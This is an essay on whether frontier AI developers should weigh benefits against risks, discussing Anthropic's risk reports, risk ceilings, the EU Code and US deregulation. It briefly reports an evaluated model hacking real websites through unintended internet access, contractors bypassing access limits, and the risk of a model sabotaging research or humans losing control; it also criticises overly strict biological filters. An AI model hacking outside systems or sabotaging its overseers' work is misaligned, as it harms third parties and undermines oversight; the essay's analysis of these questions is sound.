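| Benefits emphasised | Useful deployments, cheaper safety practices, public information | The same, plus restraint in releasing models, limits on military and surveillance uses, support for safety laws |
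| Conclusion | Passes a societal cost-benefit test | Still passes, but this could shift |

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the fullest outside account of the August benefits. The list he summarises includes Anthropic's support for state safety laws in California and Illinois, its work on labour market disruption, and its research on the character and welfare of its models. The company also counted as benefits its delay in releasing a powerful model and its refusal to give way on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

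A company that had never built the model would have had nothing to hold back, so counting restraint as a benefit makes sense only if somebody else would have built an equally powerful model and handled it worse. That may well be true, but it then becomes the main premise of the argument, and a list of Anthropic's good decisions does little to support it.

A conclusion can reasonably stay the same when the estimated risk rises. If a model does £100 billion of good and £1 billion of expected harm, the good would still far exceed the harm if the harm tripled. Even a rough published comparison of the two could have shown how large the margin was. Because Anthropic gave only ratings in words, nobody outside the company can tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" removed a hundredth of that margin or most of it.

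### How other developers treat benefits

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) includes a list of anticipated benefits at the planning stage. This lets the developer factor benefits into its decision before paying for training, but a list written that early will mostly record the company's hopes unless somebody revisits it after release.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centre on thresholds of dangerous capability and the protections required at each. A developer can satisfy such requirements without showing that the model is worth having. The requirements are closer to the safeguard test, although they set a standard of adequate protection and don't weigh each measure's burden against the harm it prevents. Anthropic's determination is therefore unusual in requiring the company to judge the model's overall worth, however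 brief that judgement is.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows what reasoning in words can do well. The model was a large advance on Claude Opus 4.6 and found software flaws well enough to be valuable to both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The company widened access in June, with safeguards.

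The reasoning about benefit was about who would get the capability first. Defenders with a head start can fix a flaw before attackers have a similar tool. A developer can't easily tell whether someone is probing for flaws to fix them or to exploit them, but it can to some extent vet who gets access, as in Glasswing.

There is some evidence that defenders have benefited. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* credits people using Claude for defence with finding more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The benefit depends on how many of those flaws people then repaired, which this count doesn't show. It also doesn't show how many would have been found anyway, or how many of them attackers would have exploited.

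Limiting access also worked less well than the plan assumed. Mowshowitz reports that a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the records and judged the risk to be low.

The wider release also had a drawback. Mowshowitz describes the filters on the later Mythos 5 as "draconian" towards everything biological. A developer can mention the loss to legitimate users in a written determination without quantifying it, but that isn't enough to decide whether the filters are too strict. Someone still has to judge how much legitimate work is worth giving up to stop one dangerous request.

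### The model Anthropic kept for itself

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release. According to Mowshowitz, the company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement for internal work. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might be keeping Model 2 internal because it is too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up.

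Keeping a model unreleased changes both its benefits and its risks, though people often treat it as the safe option. No customer can use Model 2, whether that customer is a hospital or someone writing phishing emails, so all its benefits must come through Anthropic's own work with it, such as safety research or building better models later. Some of the most serious risks remain, because someone could steal the model or it could sabotage the research it helps with. Mowshowitz thinks a theft would be extremely bad, and he criticises Anthropic for treating attacks by national governments as beyond the scope of its security measures.

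Counting the benefits of the company and leaving out most benefits of use suits Model 2 better than any other case, because Model 2 has almost no other benefits to count. But if the model's main product is a more powerful successor, its value depends on whether that successor will do more good than harm, which is what the determination was supposed to establish.

### A company judging its own worth

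Mowshowitz responded to Anthropic's favourable conclusion with "They would think that", adding that the company obviously couldn't be objective. The financial stakes have grown since. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic began selling shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, critics had released a statement, led by the Center for AI Safety, highlighting the risks the company was taking. It now has more than 1,000 signatories. A finding that Anthropic's work did more harm than good would have ruined the share sale.

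Supporters can reply that publication is a check on self-interest, and the August report does contain much that a company would rather hide. According to Mowshowitz, a retrospective review found 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access, including three in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon filters on traffic from contractors who supplied human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates that gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz's opinion of the company improved moderately because it chose to reveal such failures.

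This reply is strong on the risks, because candour about failures gives outsiders facts with which to challenge a rating. It does much less to support the judgement that benefits outweigh risks, since the company chooses, describes and values the benefits itself. In Britain, a minister who promotes a use of radiation can't rule on it, whereas Anthropic's chief executive both runs the business and approves the determination. The company's board and Trust could provide some independence, but their approval is required only when the determination relies heavily on the argument from marginal risk. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not used its power to ask for an external review of the August report, and thought it should do so next time.

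### A low rating resting on sixteen people

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found a weakness in the February report that affects the whole determination. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this rating. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer very informative because the models were scoring near the top, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. They considered whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

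METR criticized the support given for the rating, but a poorly supported rating can still be correct. Anthropic's staff know the work of its researchers better than outsiders do, and they use the model every day. But they are a small group employed by the company whose safety is in question, and a survey about replacing a junior colleague is indirect evidence about how fast AI research as a whole might accelerate.

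The weakness matters for the net-benefit test because Anthropic reached its February conclusion by finding that the risks were low and then, "with this in mind", judging that a list of unquantified benefits was enough. It didn't show that the benefits were large. If one of the low ratings loses its support, the listed benefits have to justify a danger of unknown size, and nobody had shown that they could.

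Events since then have made that question more pressing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner observes, but they show how far the assessment had moved from "very low" in nine months.

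### What would count as failing

Anthropic's policy does not set a level of risk or benefit at which its work would fail the test. Amodei writes that if the company came to believe that it wasn't possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This leaves open what evidence would lead the company to that belief. Similarly, Anthropic writes in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in circumstances its specific commitments don't cover.

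A defender of this view might answer that any fixed number would be arbitrary, and that people make many serious decisions without one, as when a jury convicts without calculating a probability. But a developer that judges itself has more need of a standard it can't adjust afterwards, because a jury has heard both sides and has no commercial interest in the outcome.

Anthropic could also say more than it does, because it already publishes rough probabilities of harm. According to Mowshowitz, the August report covers the risk that a new biological or chemical weapon causes a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone would then use the weapon or let it escape. Multiplying these gives a chance of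 between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates he reports. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

If, for illustration, Anthropic's models raised that probability by half, over and above any effect of rival models, the yearly chance at the top of the range would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. At $16 trillion a pandemic, which is surely too little for a worse disaster, the expected loss would again be $16 billion a year. At the bottom of the range it would be only $40 million. Discounts for charities and free safety tools might plausibly be worth $40 million a year. It is much harder to believe that they are worth $16 billion, unless Anthropic's example makes the whole industry noticeably safer. This calculation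 is too crude to decide the matter, but it suggests that the case for a net benefit depends mostly on that effect on the industry, so a written determination could concentrate on defending that claim.

Amodei rejects one part of this way of thinking, the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the probability by how they build and test their models. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, and a net-benefit test should take better safeguards into account. But he also accepts that nobody can reduce the risk to precisely zero, so someone still has to judge whether the benefits are worth the risk that remains after a developer has made its choices.

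On 30 November, Anthropic acted on a judgement of this kind when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay is six weeks and that Amodei may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. The delay shows that the company will sometimes postpone whatever good a new model would do. Under the policy's timetable, the next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. It will be the first since Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for automated research, and the company will have to explain again whether the benefits justify the risks.

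## The view that no benefit can buy a catastrophic risk

Whether developers weigh benefits against risks in money or in words, they can justify almost any danger by expecting a large enough benefit. Supporters of a risk ceiling want to prevent this. A risk ceiling is a level of risk, set in advance, that no model may exceed, however large its benefits. Developers weigh benefits against risks only for models that stay below it.

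Other fields commonly set ceilings on risk. HSE, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats risks above a certain level as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits associated with the activity", barring exceptional reasons. That level is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Similarly, the ICRP's radiation dose limits apply even to activities judged to do more good than harm. But they don't apply to patients, who may receive doses far above the public limit during radiotherapy because the treatment is meant to help them.

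### Risk without consent

Suppose a model raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, but also leads to treatments that lower the chance by 5 in 10,000 for the 2 billion people who can get to a good hospital. In a world of 8 billion, the model causes 800,000 deaths a year and prevents 1 million. An analyst who counts every life equally records a net gain of 200,000 lives a year. But the other 6 billion people were never asked whether they accept the added risk, and they get nothing in return.

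The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits in this way because it lets one person's gain cancel another person's danger. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. An absolute right would forbid driving, so he allows an exception when a person's exposure is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to travel. The 6 billion people in the example get no such benefit, so the model fails Hansson's condition.

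The philosopher Johann Frick works from contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible only if one could justify it to each person it affects. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death but leaves survivors unharmed. Frick defends the second vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will probably die, because it is the better gamble for every child.

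Judging by each person's prospects can permit too much. A lottery that picked citizens for fatal medical experiments might improve everyone's chance of a long life. Frick rules out such a lottery by requiring that each step be justifiable to everyone when it is taken, and nobody could justify the experiment to the person picked. This requirement gives little protection against AI risks, because a developer releasing a model doesn't know who its victims will be.

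Both philosophers therefore let benefits count towards justifying a risk of death if the people at risk share in them. This condition is demanding for frontier AI, which could endanger people who will never use it, but it concerns how benefits are spread and doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. To derive such a limit, one has to add that a low fixed limit is the best practical protection for those who would otherwise lose, because nobody can check the prospects of 8 billion people. That seems reasonable, but it also means that good evidence about who benefits could, in principle, justify a higher limit.

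### Losses that have no price

The second argument concerns losses such as the permanent loss of human control over AI. Analysts use people's choices to price small risks to life, but they can't price such a loss this way because people have never traded humanity's ability to govern itself for money. The loss would also leave people unable to correct later mistakes or any error in how they had valued it.

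Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave a deeper reason in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that some pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He argued that someone who would give up a friend for the right sum of money isn't capable of friendship. One could similarly argue that a people that would give up its self-government for enough medical progress isn't capable of self-government.

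If medical progress and human control can't be compared, neither outweighs the other, so a developer has no more reason to refuse the gamble than to take it. A ceiling on risk depends on the stronger claim that control takes absolute priority over every other good. That claim is hard to apply to probabilities because, taken literally, it would forbid a cure for malaria that raised the chance of losing control by 1 in a trillion.

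Defenders can avoid this by giving control priority only when the chance of losing it exceeds some level. Critics will rightly point out that a risk just under that level differs little from one just over it, but the same is true of speed limits, and drivers and police still need to know where the limit is. A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only total and permanent losses of control. If engineers lose control of a model for a weekend and then shut it down, an analyst can price the damage like that of any industrial accident.

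### Keeping inflated benefits out

Someone who thinks that a large enough benefit could justify a catastrophic risk may still not trust developers to estimate the benefit, because promoters often exaggerate. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecasts with actual traffic and found that planners had overestimated rail passengers by an average of 106%. The benefits of a general-purpose model are probably harder to forecast, since the rail planners were predicting a single use of a familiar technology.

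A developer has far more room to exaggerate its benefits. If it runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £100 trillion disaster, it needs £100 billion a year of benefits to break even. If a critic shows that the risk is ten times higher, the developer can reply that its model may bring forward a cure for cancer, and nobody can prove otherwise. A ceiling on risk makes that reply irrelevant because the ceiling applies however large the benefits are.

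However, a ceiling also gives the developer a stronger motive to underestimate the risk, and developers produce most of the risk estimates too, sometimes from evidence as limited as Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. The argument therefore depends on outsiders being able to check risks more easily than benefits, which is partly true. An independent laboratory can repeat a test of whether a model helps novices to grow a virus, whereas nobody can yet test a claim about a future cure. But estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic from the test result takes as much guesswork as forecasting the cure. The argument would also be weaker if somebody independent assessed the benefits, as British ministers do for new uses of radiation.

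### Proposals for a number

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. For example, a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold states what a model must not be able to do, at least without stronger safeguards. In their view, risk thresholds are more principled but much harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

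Anthropic's August 2026 estimates of the risk from new biological or chemical weapons range from roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 a year. If the ceiling were 1 in 10,000 a year, nobody could tell from these estimates whether the risk was above or below it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a much lower figure. In a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in December 2025, he asked companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, which he described as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. His figure is 10,000 times stricter than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, but that benchmark is for severe damage to a reactor core, which does not necessarily kill anyone.

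A famous precedent for setting a maximum acceptable risk of ending the world comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he recalled the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. He told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about 3 in 1 million.

| Ceiling or benchmark | Harm | Probability | Time unit |
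|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | Death of an individual | 1 in 1,000 | Per year |
| HSE, public | Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 | Per year |
| HSE, major accidents | 50 or more deaths in one event | 1 in 5,000 | Per year |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
| Compton | Destruction of the Earth | About 3 in 1 million | One bomb test |
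| Russell | Loss of control over AI | 1 in 100 million | Per year |

Limits designed for individuals don't transfer well to catastrophes. HSE's limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. If a single cause had that chance of killing everyone on Earth at once, it would not breach the limit for any individual, but the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. At Russell's figure, it would be 80.

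A limit on each model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what would happen without it, doesn't limit the absolute risk from the industry. If 100 models are each allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 1 million, their combined yearly risk could be about 1 in 10,000. Someone would have to set a total limit and divide it among developers, and none of the proposals above includes a method for doing this.

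### The acceptance rule in the EU Code

The European Union has a rule of this kind for the most capable models, though it doesn't specify a number. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act when their models pose systemic risks, including biological weapons and loss of control. The Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

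The final text does not let a developer count benefits when deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do and to apply them with a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The developer must also justify its finding in a report to the EU's AI Office, but the report is not required to cover the model's benefits.

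The Code doesn't expressly ban mentioning benefits. One of its recitals (introductory principles) encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". But that recital is about choosing between safeguards, and it gives a developer no grounds for accepting a higher risk because the model is useful. A developer that has signed the Code therefore can't satisfy it merely by finding that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

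Earlier drafts also judged acceptability by risk, and the second draft had a firmer ceiling. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required each risk to have at least one tier that the developer would consider unacceptable, potentially in the absence of adequate safeguards. Where possible, the tiers were to follow a fixed scale so that companies could be compared. Developers also had to state the conditions under which they would stop development or deployment, and those conditions did not include benefits. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required developers to compare the results of their risk analysis with acceptance criteria. The drafters considered the burden on companies, since one of their principles was that no measure should be excessive for its purpose. This principle is closer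 to the safeguard test than to weighing a model's worth.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the third draft, shows what an unacceptable tier could look like. A model reaches METR's chemical and biological tier if its guidance significantly raises the chance that non-experts succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. The developer would need adequate safeguards before releasing such a model.

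The final version of the Code normally requires only one tier that the developer's model has not yet reached. The developer must justify its tiers, but it also chooses them, and a company that expects large benefits from its product may choose lenient ones. The Code therefore keeps benefits out of the decision about a particular model, but they can still influence how much risk the tiers allow.

Companies' own policies have the same weakness. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much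 risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable meaning. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit limit still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Russell and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

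The prohibition works like a ceiling, because no expected benefit, however large, would lift it. It is stricter than the EU Code in one respect, since the Code lets each developer judge its own risks. Its two conditions match two of the arguments above. Requiring scientific consensus means the developer is not the one who estimates the risk, and public buy-in is a collective form of consent.

Neither condition is precise. The signatories gave no probability at which a system would count as safe, and scientists might agree that a risk was small while disagreeing about whether 1 in 10,000 was small enough. Public buy-in isn't the consent of each person either. A majority that expects to benefit can vote to expose a minority that doesn't, which is the problem Hansson's condition was meant to solve. (How the public currently views such risks is a separate, empirical matter.)

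### Combining a ceiling with the net-benefit test

A ceiling excludes some practices, and the net-benefit test then decides among those that remain. Let p be the yearly probability that a practice causes a catastrophe, and let p* be the ceiling. The practice may go ahead only if

p ≤ p* and B − H − C > 0

Take a ceiling of 1 in 1 million a year and a catastrophe that would cost £100 trillion. The table compares three invented models.

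| £ billion a year, except where stated | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Other harms and costs | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Net benefit | +170 | −3.01 | +29.95 |
| Ceiling | breached | met | met |
| Net-benefit test | passes | fails | passes |

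Model A has by far the largest net benefit, but its risk is 100 times the ceiling, which rules it out. Model B is very safe but not worth having, so only model C may go ahead.

Model A's developer could try to bring the risk under the ceiling by restricting access. Suppose this would cut the risk to 1 in 1 million, at a cost of £100 billion a year in lost benefits and extra checks. Even if the developer bore all of that cost, the safeguard test wouldn't require the restriction at a disproportion factor of 10, because the restriction would prevent only £9.9 billion of expected harm. The ceiling would still require it. The restricted model would also pass the net-benefit test, with a net benefit of £79.9 billion a year.

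### Every ceiling above zero is a trade-off

Economists will point out that a ceiling on risk implies a price for the catastrophe. Choosing model C over model A as it stands gives up about £140 billion a year. That choice would maximise net benefit only if the catastrophe cost more than about £1.5 quadrillion, 15 times the figure in the example. They object that it would be more honest to state that price and use it consistently.

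Compton wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Yet he was willing to accept a risk of up to 3 in 1 million of that catastrophe to win the war.

Defenders should concede that any ceiling above zero involves a trade-off, and that a ceiling of zero would forbid almost everything. Their better reply is that the trade-off is made once, in public, before anyone knows which company's product it will affect. The ceiling also doesn't correspond to a single price. If model A's benefit were £2 trillion, the price implied by rejecting it would be almost £20 quadrillion. A ceiling is meant to work this way, because people's protection shouldn't shrink whenever a developer promises more benefit, though an economist would consider the varying price inconsistent. This reply justifies having a fixed limit but doesn't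 show where the limit should be.

### Everyday risks

People impose risks of death on strangers all the time. About 400 pedestrians a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 1 in every 160,000 people, and none of them agreed to the risk. If imposing that risk is permissible, a developer may ask why it needs anyone's consent to impose a risk of 1 in 1 million.

Hansson's answer is reciprocity, since most pedestrians also use cars or buses and all of them depend on ambulances and deliveries. Drivers must carry insurance, and the courts can punish careless ones. Road deaths also happen a few at a time, so the survivors can change the rules, as they did with seat belts. An AI catastrophe could leave no insurer to pay and nobody to learn from it.

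These differences answer only part of the objection. They show why a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone is worse than each person separately facing a 1 in 1 million chance of being killed. They don't show that consent is necessary, and if a model's benefits reached everyone at risk, its risks would start to resemble those of the roads.

### The people a cure would have saved

About 60 million people die every year. If a model could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 600,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing everyone. That is ten times Russell's ceiling, but it amounts to 800 expected deaths a year among the 8 billion people now alive. Enforcing the ceiling would therefore sacrifice 750 lives for each one it protected. This calculation ignores future generations, and including them can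 change the result completely.

One reply is that killing is worse than failing to save. A surgeon may not kill one healthy person to give organs to five dying ones, and a developer that causes a pandemic is responsible for those deaths in a way that it isn't responsible for deaths from cancer. But the surgeon chooses a particular victim, while the developer creates a small risk for everyone, including the people it might cure. At 750 to 1, the distinction between killing and failing to save looks too weak to settle the question by itself. It is more persuasive when the ratio is closer to even, or when the people at risk wouldn't get the cure.

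Another reply is that a ceiling can delay benefits without ending them. Developers can release the model once they have reduced its risk, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. This is a good reason to wait when the delay is short and researchers are using it to make the model safer, although a later release doesn't help the people who die before it.

The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* dispute that society has to choose between the benefits of AI and avoiding catastrophe. They accept that AI tools may greatly improve health, but object to building systems that surpass humans at nearly everything. A limit on the most powerful general models will lead to few deaths if specialised tools can find most of the cures, but many if the cures depend on general ability. In that case, the limit's supporters would have to justify it to patients waiting for a cure.

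## The view that benefit should not have to be shown before release

Even if a developer stays under a risk ceiling, the net-benefit test would require someone to estimate its model's benefits before release. Opponents of any such requirement think nobody can make this estimate well, and that people will lose a great deal while developers try. They would let a developer release a model without showing that it is worth having, and leave it to critics to prove that it does serious harm.

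Their best argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, can earn a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. No planning board could use all such facts, because they keep changing and because statistics combine things whose differences matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions, and that he can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy.

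Many uses of a general-purpose model depend on what people know about their own work. A payroll clerk knows which spreadsheet goes wrong at the end of every month, and finds out by trying that a model can fix it. Neither the developer nor the clerk could have listed that use before release. An advance test would therefore count the few benefits that are easy to describe and miss many small ones, which together may be worth more.

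But Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. Whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus is largely a scientific question, so his argument is much stronger against testing benefits in advance than against testing risks. His argument also relies on prices, and the price of a subscription doesn't include the harm a user does to strangers.

### The burden of proof

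Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, turned this kind of argument into a rule that governments should allow new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop one must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors must first prove that their inventions are harmless. In a 2020 book quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that innovators should generally be "considered innocent until proven guilty".

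Thierer draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned against "trial without error", the demand to know how something will turn out before anyone tries it. People reduce existing hazards by trying new things, so a rule that makes new things harder to try leaves people exposed to those hazards for longer. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer adds that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer because engineers learned from failures.

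He allows an exception for "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm, and notes that governments already restrict uranium and bazookas. He also sets out when precaution might make sense and when it generally doesn't. The last column of the table applies his conditions to a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help.

| Precaution might make sense if the harm is | It generally doesn't if the harm is | Pandemic started with a model's help |
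|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable | Improbable in any one year |
| Tangible | Intangible | Tangible |
| Immediate | Distant or on an unclear timeline | Unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible | Irreversible |
| Catastrophic | Mundane | Catastrophic |

The pandemic meets three of the five conditions, and Thierer doesn't explain how to decide a case that meets only some of them. The requirement of high probability is the weakest part of the scheme, because an improbable disaster can still have a large expected loss.

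A burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because it then decides the case. Courts presume innocence partly because they consider jailing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. The burden for a technology should likewise depend on which mistake is worse. If a regulator wrongly blocks a note-taking app, people lose a useful product and may never know it, whereas if it allows a bad one, customers notice the faults and leave. Thierer's rule suits such products, but it is much harder to defend for a product whose failure could kill millions before anyone could withdraw it.

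### Incumbents and the uses officials can picture

A benefit test would also favour companies that already have customers. An established developer can submit years of usage records and hire economists to value them, whereas a start-up has only a plan. The people who would gain from a product that doesn't exist yet can't lobby for it, and Thierer quotes the congressman Jim Cooper's remark that "the future has no lobbyists." Officials are also likely to give most credit to uses they can easily picture, such as cancer research, and little to uses that sound trivial or strange.

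One of Thierer's examples is 23andMe, which sold a $99 home genetic test. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, ordered the company to stop marketing health information with the test. The FDA later allowed only a limited version of that information back on the market.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes a similar complaint about AI regulation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. (The DMV is the office that issues driving licences in the US.) Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller developers or less capable models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than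 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them.

These arguments are reasonable defences of safety rules, but they give little support to a benefit test. A kitchen inspector, for example, checks for rats without assessing whether the city needs another restaurant.

### Open weights and US federal policy

People who want AI developers to publish their models' weights often hold this view. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should treat powerful open models as "permitted by default". Under its proposal, governments would restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply in another way, and only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence.

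The commentary also makes Hayek's point about knowledge, arguing that the people who deploy a model understand their own needs better than researchers at large technology companies do. By then, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These figures show that developers experimented a lot, but they don't measure how many of the versions were useful. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* extends the argument to risk, claiming that outsiders who test an open model teach its developer about its dangers.

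US federal policy has moved in the same direction. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's order on AI risks. His administration also cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's executive order of 2 June, credits America's lead partly to the country's approach to regulation, saying "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It asks developers to show certain new models to the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, but McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes this as voluntary.

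Officials have rejected advance approval. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said "There will not be an FDA for AI" in an interview reported in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He thought licensing would put "sand in the gears" of innovation. At a G20 meeting in September, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to apply existing laws to AI and write new ones only for novel situations, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

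The opposite proposal also has prominent supporters. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton wants an approval system like the FDA's. A full copy of that system would include a benefit test, because the FDA requires evidence that a drug is both safe and effective. Congress is unlikely to create such a system soon. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any AI bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

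The administration has intervened more than these statements suggest. ChinaTechNews reports that it delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds, and Kahn writes that in June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, whose rules the government had still not published in October. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had backed deregulation called this improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden proposed. But the stated reason for these interventions was security, and they don't appear to have required any developer to show that its model would do good.

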